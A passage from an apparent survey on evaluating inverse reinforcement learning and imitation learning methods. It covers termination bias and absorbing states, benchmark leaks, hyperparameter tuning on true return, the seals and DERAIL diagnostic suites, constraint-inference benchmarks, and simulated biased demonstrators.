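If the discriminator has learned nothing, it outputs 0.5 at every step. A reward of −ln(1 − D) then gives the policy 0.693 per step, for a total of 693 if Hopper stays upright for 1,000 steps and 35 if it falls at step 50. The policy therefore learns to stay upright, which Hopper's true reward also encourages. With ln D, both totals are negative, and the best policy is to fall as soon as possible. Discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces the positive totals to 69.3 and 27.4, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

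A constant reward is neutral only if every episode has the same length. When the policy can end an episode, the algorithm implicitly assigns a reward of 0 to all the time after the end. A constant positive reward therefore encourages the policy to prolong episodes, and a negative one encourages it to end them. This effect, called termination bias, occurs whatever the demonstrations show.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested a constant reward on Hopper. They fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5 and trained a policy on −ln(1 − D) without demonstrations. The policy reached a true return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning. Standing still for a full episode also gives a return of about 1,000, so the policy may have learned little more than balance.

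The bias is a problem in tasks the robot should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. With the best possible discriminator between these two policies, −ln(1 − D) gives the following rewards.

| Move | Share of demonstrator's moves | Share of looping policy's moves | D | Reward |
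|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the demonstrator's route returns 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78. The looping route returns 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as not the demonstrator's, but it can only give that step a reward of 0, and the loop lets the policy collect the first move's reward twice. The demonstrator's route would have the higher return only if the first move's reward were less than about 2% of the last move's.

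AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it can still encourage the policy to end episodes early. At the start of training, the policy performs poorly and the discriminator easily distinguishes its steps from the expert's. If D is 0.1, each step has a reward of −2.197, so the policy can avoid further negative rewards by falling, which ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

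The guarantee that Fu and colleagues give for AIRL also holds only up to an added constant, which matters in Hopper because falling ends the episode. A policy at the 3,800 threshold earns 3.8 a step. If the inferred reward is too low by 5 everywhere, the same policy gets −1.2 a step, and an agent retrained on that reward would do better to fall immediately, even though the reward is otherwise correct.

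### Absorbing states

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the time after the end instead of assuming that it is 0. They add an absorbing state, which the robot enters when an episode terminates and never leaves. In the data it has an extra input set to 1, with every other input at 0. They append this state to the recordings of both the demonstrator and the policy, and the discriminator scores it like any other. The return from the last real step then becomes

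r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ).

In the example with D = 0.5 everywhere, the absorbing state now also gives a reward of 0.693 per step. With γ = 0.99, the policy that falls at step 50 gets a discounted reward of 27.4 before the fall and 41.9 after it. The total is 69.3, the same as for staying up, so an uninformed discriminator no longer gives either policy a higher return.

Once the discriminator has learned something, the demonstrations determine whether the policy prefers to reach the absorbing state or avoid it. If the demonstrator never falls, only the policy's recordings contain the absorbing state, and D drops towards 0 there. The reward in that state is then close to zero under −ln(1 − D). Under ln D it is −4.6 a step at D = 0.01, far worse than for an ordinary step. The policy therefore learns to stay up with either formula. If the demonstrator reaches a goal quickly, its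 recordings also contain the absorbing state, so the policy has a reason to get there.

Kostrikov and colleagues let the algorithm learn the value from the added transitions because adding the formula's last term directly was much less stable. They tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks in as few steps as possible. Without absorbing states, the reward −ln(1 − D) failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while the corrected method quickly learned to imitate.

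Orsini and colleagues tested the remedy in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Five of their ten tasks, including every robot in the standard set except HalfCheetah, end early after bad behaviour. Without absorbing states, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on those five tasks. With absorbing states, that advantage disappeared. AIRL's formula then did best in all the environments with simulated demonstrators, slightly ahead of ln D, while −ln(1 − D) did best on human demonstrations. Much of the earlier advantage had therefore come from the sign of the reward, so differences in sign may partly explain how methods with different formulas rank.

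A tester can also remove the problem by giving every episode the same length. A robot that falls then lies on the ground until step 1,000, and under a constant reward it gets the same total as a robot that runs. The two EarlyTerm tasks, described in a later section, test for this bias directly.

### Visible scores and missing positions

Researchers also use Atari video games as test tasks. The true reward there is usually the change in the score, which is usually shown on the screen. A learner that receives screen images can work out that rising digits go with good play. Its inferred reward would then be nearly perfect on the test but useless in any task without a displayed score. Covering the digits removes the leak. Gymnasium's robot tasks display no score, but the environment returns each term of Hopper's reward at every step in a separate record called "info", which must be kept from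 the learner.

The opposite fault is an observation that lacks something the reward depends on. Hopper computes its forward reward from the torso's horizontal position before and after each step, but its observation omits that position by default. The observation does include the torso's velocity at a single moment, so the learner can estimate the reward closely, but not exactly, because the true reward uses the average velocity over the step. If a method then falls slightly short, the tester can't tell whether the method or the observation caused the shortfall.

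Including the position also has a drawback. The Farama Foundation notes that leaving it out can encourage behaviour that does not depend on location. With the position included, a learner could reward the particular places the demonstrator passed through instead of forward movement. Testing the robot from a different starting position would reveal this.

### Tuning on the true return

Every learning algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings that someone has to choose, such as the learning rate or network size. Adversarial methods have two sets, one for the policy and one for the discriminator. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people try many combinations and keep the one with the highest return. Doing this in a hidden-reward test uses the true reward before the method has finished, and a user with a real task would not have that reward.

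In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), the researchers evaluated the policy ten times during training for each combination of settings and kept the highest average reward. An optimiser then searched for the combination that maximised this number. The researchers therefore used the true reward to choose both the settings and the checkpoint, the saved copy of the policy from one point in training. Taking a maximum also favours lucky measurements. If all ten checkpoints were equally good and each normalised score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would overstate performance by about 0.08 on average.

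In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) measured how much the practice matters by training over 10,000 agents on the five robots and on four tasks for a simulated hand. They compared behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to that of Kostrikov and colleagues, and PWIL, which matches the demonstrator's state-action distribution without a discriminator. For each method and task, they trained agents with 100 combinations of settings, then simulated a practitioner who tries 25 of them and keeps the one that looks best.

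When the practitioner selected by true return, all three methods matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task. Some policies did significantly better than the demonstrator they were supposed to copy, which Hussenot and colleagues attribute to this way of selecting. On the hand tasks, scores dropped considerably when the practitioner had to select without the true return.

Of the substitutes they tried, state divergence worked best. It measures how far the states the policy visits are from those in the demonstrations. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of states has to move to match the other. If the demonstrator's speeds were 2 and 3 and the policy's were 2 and 5, the distance would be 1. When the practitioner used this measure to choose both the method and its settings, the policies performed about as well as the demonstrator. Comparing actions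 on the demonstrator's states worked less well because it ignores the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

The learned reward itself was a poor guide to policy quality. It keeps changing during adversarial training, and its scale depends on the settings, so a run with a higher learned return does not necessarily have a better policy. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) raises the same concern about using its own reward to choose checkpoints. It proposes dividing the policy's learned reward by the expert's, which should cancel errors common to both.

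Hussenot and colleagues also tried choosing settings on one task, where the true reward is available, and using them on another. The normalised scores below are for the adversarial method. The diagonal shows the scores when they chose the settings using the true return on the same task.

| Settings chosen on | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
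| HalfCheetah | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Hopper | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Humanoid | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 1.01 |

Settings that score 1.19 on Hopper score 0.12 on Ant and 0.06 on Humanoid. Someone who read only the diagonal, where settings are tested on the same task they were chosen on, would conclude that the method solves all five tasks. Choosing settings on several other tasks worked better than choosing them on one, but not as well as choosing them by state divergence on the task itself.

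State divergence compares only behaviour, so in IRL it is a fair way to choose settings but no substitute for scoring the inferred reward.

The problem persists. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* gives separate values of its two main settings for each of 18 datasets, one ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other from 3 to 30. It also tests how sensitive the results are to these settings, which a user with a new task and no reward would need to know. *Value from Observations* plots results for a range of settings and finds that many of them improve one of its methods. Such plots are more useful than a single tuned score because they show what users can expect when they can't tune the settings.

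### The renovated environments in seals

*seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a package of environments for testing reward learning and imitation learning methods. Some are small diagnostic tasks. Others are "renovated" versions of standard benchmarks. In these, the developers removed clues such as episode boundaries and visible scores, and added any observations that the reward depends on.

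seals makes two changes to the MuJoCo robot tasks. *imitation* (2022), which presents a companion library of learning algorithms, explains that observations always include the robot's position and that episodes no longer end when the robot becomes unhealthy. Hopper, Ant and Walker2d needed the second change, while episodes with HalfCheetah and Swimmer, a snake-like robot, already never ended early. The changes to the Atari games are less complete. According to *Releases* from HumanCompatibleAI, the group that publishes seals, the developers added score masking for seven games, but the package's description still warns that most Atari observations include the score.

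The package is available but appears dormant. In October 2026 the latest release was still 0.2.1, which HumanCompatibleAI labels "early beta" and describes as under active development. In June 2025 the software index ecosyste.ms dated the last change to the code repository to 19 September 2023. The repository had seven open issues, and its owners had not archived it. Its *Installation Instructions* still list MuJoCo 1.5 as a requirement, although a later release moved the package to Gymnasium.

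Ageing dependencies are a practical risk. In 2022 the renovated robots were built on version 3 of the Gym tasks, which the Farama Foundation has since moved out of Gymnasium into a separate package. To reproduce older results, it is best to install the software versions of that time. For a new test on Hopper, it may be easier to make both changes in Gymnasium's version 5 by setting `terminate_when_unhealthy` and `exclude_current_positions_from_observation` to false. Version 5 also stops giving a fallen robot the healthy bonus, so the true reward still distinguishes standing from lying down.

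### Checklist for a robot test

1. State the task version and the weight of every reward term, along with the random and demonstrator returns used for normalising.
2. Give all episodes the same length, or add absorbing states to both the demonstrator's and the policy's recordings. Do not record the 1,000-step cut-off as a fall.
3. Train one policy on a reward of +1 per step and another on −1, and print their scores next to the method's. Whatever they achieve required no demonstrations.
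4. Use the same formula for turning D into a reward in every adversarial method under comparison, unless the formula is what the test is about.
5. Try to compute the true reward from the learner's observations alone. If that fails, add what is missing.
6. Mask any score in the observations and keep the simulator's reward records out of the learner's inputs.
7. Choose settings and checkpoints by state divergence, or on other tasks, before looking at the true return. Report how many combinations you tried and how much the scores varied among them.

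## Test suites built to isolate one failure each

When a method scores badly on Hopper, the cause may be termination bias, a missing input, poorly chosen settings or a bug, and the tester cannot tell which from the score alone. Software engineers have the same trouble with large programs, so they write unit tests, short checks that each exercise one part. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied this idea to ordinary reinforcement learning, with small experiments that each target one core capability. In *DERAIL* (Diagnostic Environments for Reward And Imitation Learning), Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) followed with what they believe is the first such suite for methods that learn a reward or a policy from human data.

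Freire and colleagues designed the suite by three rules:

- **Isolation:** each task tests a single capability or a single known failure, so a bad score points to its cause.
- **Parsimony:** each task is as simple as possible, so that tests run quickly, testers can afford many repeats, and even tabular methods can take part.
- **Coverage:** the tasks together span a broad range of capabilities. This, they write, "gives confidence that an algorithm passing all diagnostic tasks will perform well" on general ones.

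Anyone can check isolation and parsimony by reading a task's definition, but the claim attached to coverage needs evidence because it is a prediction about other environments.

### The tasks and the protocol

The methods tested included maximum entropy IRL, maximum causal entropy IRL (a later correction of it), GAIL, AIRL and behavioural cloning. Another method learned a reward from preferences, which are judgements about which of two clips of behaviour is better. In these tests, the judgements came from the true reward.

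Freire and colleagues tested more than one implementation of GAIL and AIRL. They took both algorithms from the *imitation* library and from the code that Fu released with the AIRL paper, and they took a third version of GAIL from Stable Baselines, a general reinforcement learning library. The table names the implementation in brackets where it made a difference.

| Task | What it tests | True reward | Did badly |
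|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Actions with chance outcomes | 1 per step at the goal, −100 per step in a trap | Maximum entropy IRL |
| EarlyTerm+ | Bias towards ending episodes | 1 per step | GAIL (Fu); preference learning in some runs |
| EarlyTerm− | Bias towards prolonging episodes | −1 per step | GAIL (*imitation*, Stable Baselines); preference learning in some runs |
| NoisyObs | Ignoring 20 random inputs | 1 per step in the centre of a 5 × 5 grid | GAIL (Stable Baselines) |
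| Branching | Exploration | 1 for making ten correct choices in a row | Preference learning |
| Parabola | Continuous actions | Minus the squared distance from a random curve | Behavioural cloning, GAIL (Stable Baselines), AIRL (Fu) |
| LargestSum | Many inputs | 1 for picking the half of a 50-number list with the larger sum | Methods whose reward ignores actions; most others fell short of the expert |
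| InitShift | A start that the demonstrator never visited | 2, 1 or −1 at the end | Every method that learns from demonstrations |
| ProcGoal | Positions not seen in training | Minus the distance to the goal | GAIL (Stable Baselines) |
| Sort | Learning to compare numbers | The gain in correctly placed numbers, plus 1 per step once all are in place | Behavioural cloning |

Freire and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds. Methods that learn from demonstrations also received 500,000 steps of expert behaviour. The demonstrators were optimal policies, computed by value iteration in the discrete tasks and written by hand in the rest. Nobody tuned the methods, which mostly ran on default settings. This rules out tuning on the true return, but a low score may mean only that the defaults suit the task badly.

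DERAIL scores each method by the normalised return of the policy it learned. It calculates this return exactly for tasks with discrete states and averages over 1,000 episodes for the others. It does not freeze the inferred rewards and retrain on them, so its results measure how well the learned policies perform and are only indirect evidence about the rewards.

### RiskyPath

In RiskyPath, the agent starts in state 0 and can reach the goal, state 2, through state 1. It can also try a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a trap, state 3. The agent stays in the goal or the trap until the episode ends. The comparison of the two routes below counts five visited states per episode.

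| Route | States visited | Return R | exp R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 20.1 |
| Shortcut that succeeds | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 54.6 |
| Shortcut that fails | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | −400 | about 0 |

The shortcut returns (4 − 400) / 2 = −198 on average, so an optimal demonstrator always takes the safe path. But under the exp R assumption of maximum entropy IRL and the true reward, a successful shortcut is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the safe path, and a failed one almost never happens, because the assumption treats the shortcut's outcome as the demonstrator's choice rather than luck. Weighting each trajectory by the environment's probability, as Snoswell and colleagues do, halves that ratio to 1.36, so the successful shortcut is still more likely than the safe path.

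Matching the recordings does not correct the mistake, because maximum entropy IRL only has to match the average number of visits to each state. The demonstrator visits state 1 once and state 2 three times. An equal mix of successful shortcuts (no visits to state 1, four to state 2) and slower trips that wait one extra step in state 1 (two visits to each) has the same averages. The method favours mixtures of this kind because it spreads probability as widely as the match allows. In the real environment, a policy that followed the equal mix would take the shortcut half the time and fall into the trap on half of those attempts, so its average return would be −98 instead of 3.

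Maximum causal entropy IRL averages over an action's possible outcomes before comparing actions, so it assigns the shortcut a value of −198 under the true reward. As Freire and colleagues had expected, it did well on RiskyPath and maximum entropy IRL did badly. The other methods avoided this failure because they evaluate individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

Anyone who rebuilds the task should use the version in the paper's main text. In the appendix, a failed shortcut leads to state 1 instead of the trap, which would make the shortcut the better choice. The appendix also omits the minus sign from Parabola's reward.

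### The EarlyTerm pair

The two EarlyTerm tasks adapt the small looping example that Kostrikov and colleagues used to explain termination bias. The agent moves from state 0 to state 1, where it can go back or step into a terminal state. An episode lasts at most ten steps. The reward for each step is 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep looping in the first task and terminate as soon as possible in the second.

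| | Ends at the first chance | Random policy | Continues for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyTerm+, return | 2 | 3.9 | 10 |
| EarlyTerm+, normalised score | −0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| EarlyTerm−, return | −2 | −3.9 | −10 |
| EarlyTerm−, normalised score | 1 | 0 | −3.27 |

A method that always prolongs episodes gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm+ without learning anything from the demonstrations. The same method fails EarlyTerm−, so a tester needs both tasks, but Hopper resembles only EarlyTerm+.

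The GAIL programs from *imitation* and Stable Baselines matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. Fu's version of GAIL did the reverse. Freire and colleagues cut off negative scores on EarlyTerm− at −1 to keep their range similar to that of the other tasks, so their summary understates the failures there.

Preference learning's performance on this pair ranged from random to expert. The program compares clips of equal length, and in these tasks all such clips have the same true return. The comparisons therefore provide no information about the reward, and the method keeps whatever reward its network started with. A random reward sometimes leads to the right behaviour in an environment this simple.

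### InitShift

InitShift is a tree in which the agent goes left or right twice. From state 0 it goes left to state 1 or right to state 2, and from there to one of four end states, which give rewards of 1, −1, −1 and 2 from left to right. The demonstrator starts in state 0 and goes right twice to get the reward of 2. The learner starts in state 1, where going left gives 1 and going right gives −1. The *seals* package provides the two starting points as separate training and test environments, according to seals' *Diagnostic Tasks*.

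No recording includes state 1 or either of the end states below it, so more recordings would not help, just as they would not with the unvisited cells of the corridor. No method could find the answer in those recordings, so failing InitShift is not by itself evidence of a design fault.

The methods failed by different amounts. A random policy averages 0 in the learner's part of the tree, and methods whose reward depends only on the state scored close to 0. Methods whose reward also depends on the action did worse than random, because the demonstrator's recorded moves are all to the right and these methods learned to reward moving right. An inferred reward that extends the demonstrator's actions to new situations can therefore do more harm than one with no information about those situations.

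Preference learning solved the task easily because it compares trajectories that start where the learner starts. MAGICAL, a benchmark covered in a later section, changes the environment between demonstration and test in more varied ways.

### Policies, rewards and exploration

Among the remaining tasks, behavioural cloning matched the expert on LargestSum and ProcGoal, came close on NoisyObs, and did about as well as a random policy on Parabola and Sort. Freire and colleagues conjecture that methods which learn a reward cope better than cloning with new states because they are biased towards goal-directed behaviour. ProcGoal is some evidence against this, since most of its initial states are also new. Freire and colleagues think ProcGoal's discrete states and actions may have made it easier for cloning.

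The difference between the two forms of AIRL in *imitation* matters more for judging inferred rewards. In DERAIL, the version with a state-action reward scored higher on most tasks, although Fu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the state-only version. An action-dependent reward can directly favor the demonstrator's actions, which makes planning easier. A tester who chose between the two forms by these scores would usually pick the one with less reason to believe it had found the true reward. LargestSum is a special case because its true reward depends on the action, so a state-only reward cannot represent it.

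Sort also shows that a low score can't always be blamed on the learned reward. As a check, Freire and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on the true reward, and it did not always reach the expert's level on Sort.

They also used the suite to repair a method. Preference learning did poorly on Branching, where a random sequence of ten two-way choices has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the reward. The clips it compares come from its current policy, which it trains on its current estimate of the reward. If the policy happens to reach a good new state, the reward estimate there is arbitrary and probably lower than the estimate for a familiar, mediocre one. Training then steers the policy away from the new state, so the method gets no comparisons that could correct the estimate.

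Freire and colleagues tried three changes. Slower policy training helped only modestly on Branching. A bonus for actions that were rare in earlier comparisons helped on Branching and LargestSum but hurt on Parabola and ProcGoal, perhaps because the policy explored too much. Taking a random action 10% of the time when generating clips gave similar or better returns on every task. On a robot task, the benefit of more exploration and the harm from too much could have cancelled out in a single score.

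### One algorithm, several programs

The three versions of GAIL implement the same published algorithm, but the *imitation* version outperformed the Stable Baselines version on every task, with significant gaps on NoisyObs, Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal. For AIRL, the *imitation* version came close to the expert on Parabola, while Fu's code did worse than random. Fu's code did better on ProcGoal, however, so the differences don't come simply from one program being faulty. A new method's reported margin over GAIL or AIRL may therefore depend on which implementation the researchers ran.

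Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem, and adversarial methods inherit it because they use reinforcement learning to train their policies. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three were superhuman in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15%. Even the better three differed significantly from one another on nine games.

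The causes were mostly small differences in code. In a pilot study of another algorithm, DQN, one library began reducing the agent's random exploration immediately, and another began much later. When Hundal and colleagues repeated a published comparison with a different implementation of one algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested were reversed. They identified 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated implementations as interchangeable.

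They recommend running implementations side by side on a large set of environments. That reveals a difference, but they had to read the source code to explain it. Diagnostic tasks can shorten the search for the cause. A program that passes EarlyTerm+ and fails EarlyTerm− almost certainly has a problem with the sign of its reward or its treatment of terminal states. It is worth running an existing IRL program on that pair and on Parabola before comparing a new method with it, and naming its library and version in the results.

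### Hidden constraints

Researchers have built a similar test for a related problem, in which the learner knows the reward and has to infer rules that limited the demonstrator, such as areas it had to avoid. They give the learner the reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same behaviour. Even with the reward known, they conventionally look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

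Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew four maps of forbidden cells on a 7 × 7 grid. They calculated expert behaviour under each map, hid the map from four methods, and compared the maps the methods recovered with the true ones. The recovered maps differed substantially from the true ones and usually forbade too many cells, but three of the four methods still learned policies that matched the expert's well.

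A demonstrator's path is weak evidence about the cells it misses. A direct route between opposite corners of a 7×7 grid crosses 13 of the 49 cells, and a learner trained only on this route cannot determine whether the other 36 are forbidden or just out of the way. Forbidding all of them would reproduce the route perfectly but fail as soon as the destination moved. Two of the methods penalize larger constraint sets, but the penalty had limited effect.

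The benchmark also includes larger tasks with constraints that the testers wrote. In a variant of HalfCheetah, running backwards is easier than running forwards, but the robot must not go more than 3 units behind the origin. In Biased Pendulum, a cart balances a pole and earns more reward further to the left, up to a maximum at position −0.01. Everything from −0.015 leftwards is forbidden, so the ideal positions form a strip 0.005 wide. Liu and colleagues measured how often a policy violated the constraint and how much reward it collected before doing so. On Biased Pendulum, the best method violated the constraint in 39% of runs and the worst in all of them.

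They first checked that each constraint mattered by confirming that an agent unaware of it tended to break it. For driving tasks built from recordings of German motorways, they set the speed limit at 40 metres per second. They rejected limits of 30 and 35 because many cars in the recordings start above those speeds, and in those scenarios every policy would have broken the rule, whatever the learner had inferred. Even in these tasks the demonstrators were trained agents, because nobody knows the exact rules the human drivers followed.

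### Whether a pass carries over to larger tasks

The constraint benchmark is a rough check on the coverage claim because it runs the same four methods on small grids and on robots. In the table, "reward" means the reward collected before the first violation.

| Method | Policy on the grids | HalfCheetah, violations | HalfCheetah, reward | Swimmer, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | matches the expert less well | 0% | 3,478 | 42% |
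| Binary classifier | matches | 47% | 870 | 84% |
| Maximum entropy | matches | 40% | 3,025 | 88% |
| Variational (learns a distribution over constraints) | matches | 0% | 3,806 | 59% |

The adversarial method was the weakest on the grids, but on the robots it broke the rules no more often than any other method in this table. Good behaviour on the grids did not predict good behaviour on the robots. Four methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and the grid versions trained their policies with a different algorithm.

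The evidence on AIRL is also discouraging. In DERAIL, the *imitation* version of AIRL with a state-action reward was among the best methods overall, with high returns on most tasks and less variation between runs than most other methods. Two years later, *imitation* reported AIRL's returns on five robots, which correspond to normalised scores of 1.02 on Hopper, 0.99 on HalfCheetah and 0.93 on Swimmer, but only 0.28 on Walker and 0.09 on Ant.

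AIRL struggled with 50 inputs in LargestSum, which suggested it might also struggle on Ant, which has more than 100. That result gave no reason to expect trouble on Walker, which has about as few inputs as HalfCheetah. The developers moved the library to different underlying software between the two sets of results, so the code was not identical. They also point out that the AIRL paper never tested Walker and used a custom version of Ant.

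An algorithm can also fail a diagnostic and still do well on other tasks. The same library's GAIL implementation failed EarlyTerm− in 2020 but scored at least 0.88 on all five robot tasks in 2022. Those tasks have fixed-length episodes, so the bias that EarlyTerm− detects has no effect on them. The diagnostic result is still useful because it shows which tasks the fault would affect.

The most encouraging evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides small environments in which a tester can adjust one difficulty at a time, such as delayed rewards or irrelevant inputs. In a toy task of moving an object to a target, performance depended strongly on the time unit, the length of one step. Tuning the time unit on more complex tasks, including HalfCheetah, then doubled performance in some cases. A toy run took about 35 seconds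 on one laptop core, compared with four days of processor time for one run on an Atari game. But the finding concerns a setting of the environment, and the agents had access to the reward.

Nobody seems to have tested the coverage claim directly for reward inference. Testing it would require scoring many methods on both the diagnostic tasks and larger ones, then checking whether the diagnostic scores predict the scores on the larger tasks better than chance. Rajan and colleagues' software would be useful for this because it can add some of the same difficulties to Atari and MuJoCo tasks. For example, a tester could add irrelevant inputs to HalfCheetah and see whether the methods that struggle on NoisyObs also lose the most performance there.

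Freire and colleagues expected to extend DERAIL in response to feedback, but seals still lists only the original tasks. They chose those tasks from their own experience and from published accounts of design flaws, so the suite is best at catching faults people had already noticed. Because each task isolates one difficulty, the suite cannot detect a failure that appears only when two difficulties occur together, such as noisy inputs in a task that is hard to explore. Every demonstrator is optimal and supplies 500,000 steps, so a method can pass the suite and still fail when demonstrations are few or contain mistakes.

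## Choosing and simulating the demonstrator

All of DERAIL's demonstrators are optimal, and the trained agents in the robot tasks are meant to be nearly optimal. People make mistakes, some of them consistently. Because the demonstrator in a hidden-reward test is a program, the tester can choose which mistakes it makes, and that choice largely determines what we can conclude from a good score.

### From perfect to biased

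The least realistic choice is an exactly optimal policy, which value iteration supplies in a tabular world. A Boltzmann demonstrator is a little closer to a person, since it makes random mistakes but makes costly ones less often. It picks action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then continuing optimally, and the sum runs over all actions b. The rationality parameter β sets how rare the mistakes are. With two actions, only the difference between their values matters. In the small world used earlier to explain shaping, the route through B returns 0.8 more than the route through C.

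| β | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so a published β means little unless the tester also states the size of the rewards.

A demonstrator with a programmed bias makes the same mistake repeatedly. Testers usually create such a demonstrator by changing one part of value iteration.

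| Bias | Change to the planning | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts more heavily | Misses distant rewards |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first, then slowly | Gives in to nearby temptations |
| Overconfidence | Overrates the probability of the likeliest outcome | Takes risky short cuts |
| Underconfidence | Underrates that probability | Makes long detours |
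| Loss aversion | Counts losses more heavily than gains | Avoids penalties at too high a price |

A demonstrator that discounts hyperbolically can change its mind as a reward gets closer. A common formula divides the value of a reward that is D days away by 1 + kD. A person with k = 0.2 values $100 in 30 days at $14.29 today and $110 in 31 days at $15.28, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is worth only $91.67 to them, so they take the $100. An agent with an ordinary discount factor never changes its mind in this way.

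Recent work models other departures from optimal behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a demonstrator that is still learning the reward. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule on its current estimate, and its average error shrinks towards zero over time, whereas an ordinary Boltzmann demonstrator with a fixed β never improves. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate a demonstrator's attentional biases from its actions. They applied their method to simulated drivers in traffic scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset.

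### Circular tests

If a Boltzmann program generates the recordings and the learner assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator, the learner's model of the behaviour is exactly right. A bad score then points to a bug, too little data or an ambiguous reward. A good score shows that the inference works, but it isn't evidence that the assumption fits other demonstrators, because the tester made it true for this one. Testing the assumption requires a demonstrator that wasn't built to follow it, such as a different program or a person.

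Tests of IRL are often circular, because the simulated demonstrator behaves much as the IRL method assumes. The Objectworld experiments of Levine and colleagues and of Kalweit and colleagues were circular in this way. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) simulates Boltzmann demonstrators and trains maximum entropy IRL, which assumes much the same behaviour.

Giving the learner the wrong β is a weaker challenge than it looks. If the demonstrator has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner can explain the behaviour perfectly by doubling every reward, provided that its permitted range of rewards includes the doubled ones. Doubling leaves the best policy unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for a closely related model.

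With few demonstrations, or a prior that favours rewards of a certain size, a wrong β can still do harm. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a Bayesian method on all 16 combinations of four true and four assumed values of β, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. The effect of a wrong value depended on the number of demonstrations, and a β set slightly too low did less harm than one set too high. This is probably because a learner that assumes too high a β treats the demonstrator's mistakes as preferences.

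### How mistakes can reveal the reward

An optimal demonstrator's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. In the small world, it would be the same whether the reward for the step from B to the end was 2 or the inflated 200. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 would behave differently, because it makes the error of going through C 31% of the time if the reward is 2 and practically never if it is 200.

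Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that a Boltzmann demonstrator's policy can identify the reward completely even when a rational demonstrator's behaviour contains no information about it. In their example, one action gives a reward of θ, a positive integer, and the other gives 0. A rational demonstrator always takes the first action, whatever the value of θ. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so θ can be determined from its exact policy.

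The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probabilities. In practice it has to estimate them from recordings, and it needs many recorded choices to estimate how often a rare mistake occurs. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the worse action about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10. A tester who wants the noise to be informative needs a β low enough for mistakes to appear in the recordings.

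Chan and colleagues found that systematic biases can also help if the learner knows about them. They built 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards, and calculated the exact Bayesian posterior after each recording. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the true reward's posterior probability. If all 64 candidates are equally likely at first, the loss starts at 4.16, and it falls to 0 when the learner is certain of the true reward.

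Eight kinds of irrationality were tested at various strengths. When the recordings were long enough, seven of them led to better inference than rational behaviour at some strength. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. With 30-step recordings, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist that overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

A driving simulation shows the mechanism. The car has to merge into a lane between two other cars, and the four candidate rewards differ in how much the driver cares about speed. The learner knows how many steps ahead the driver plans.

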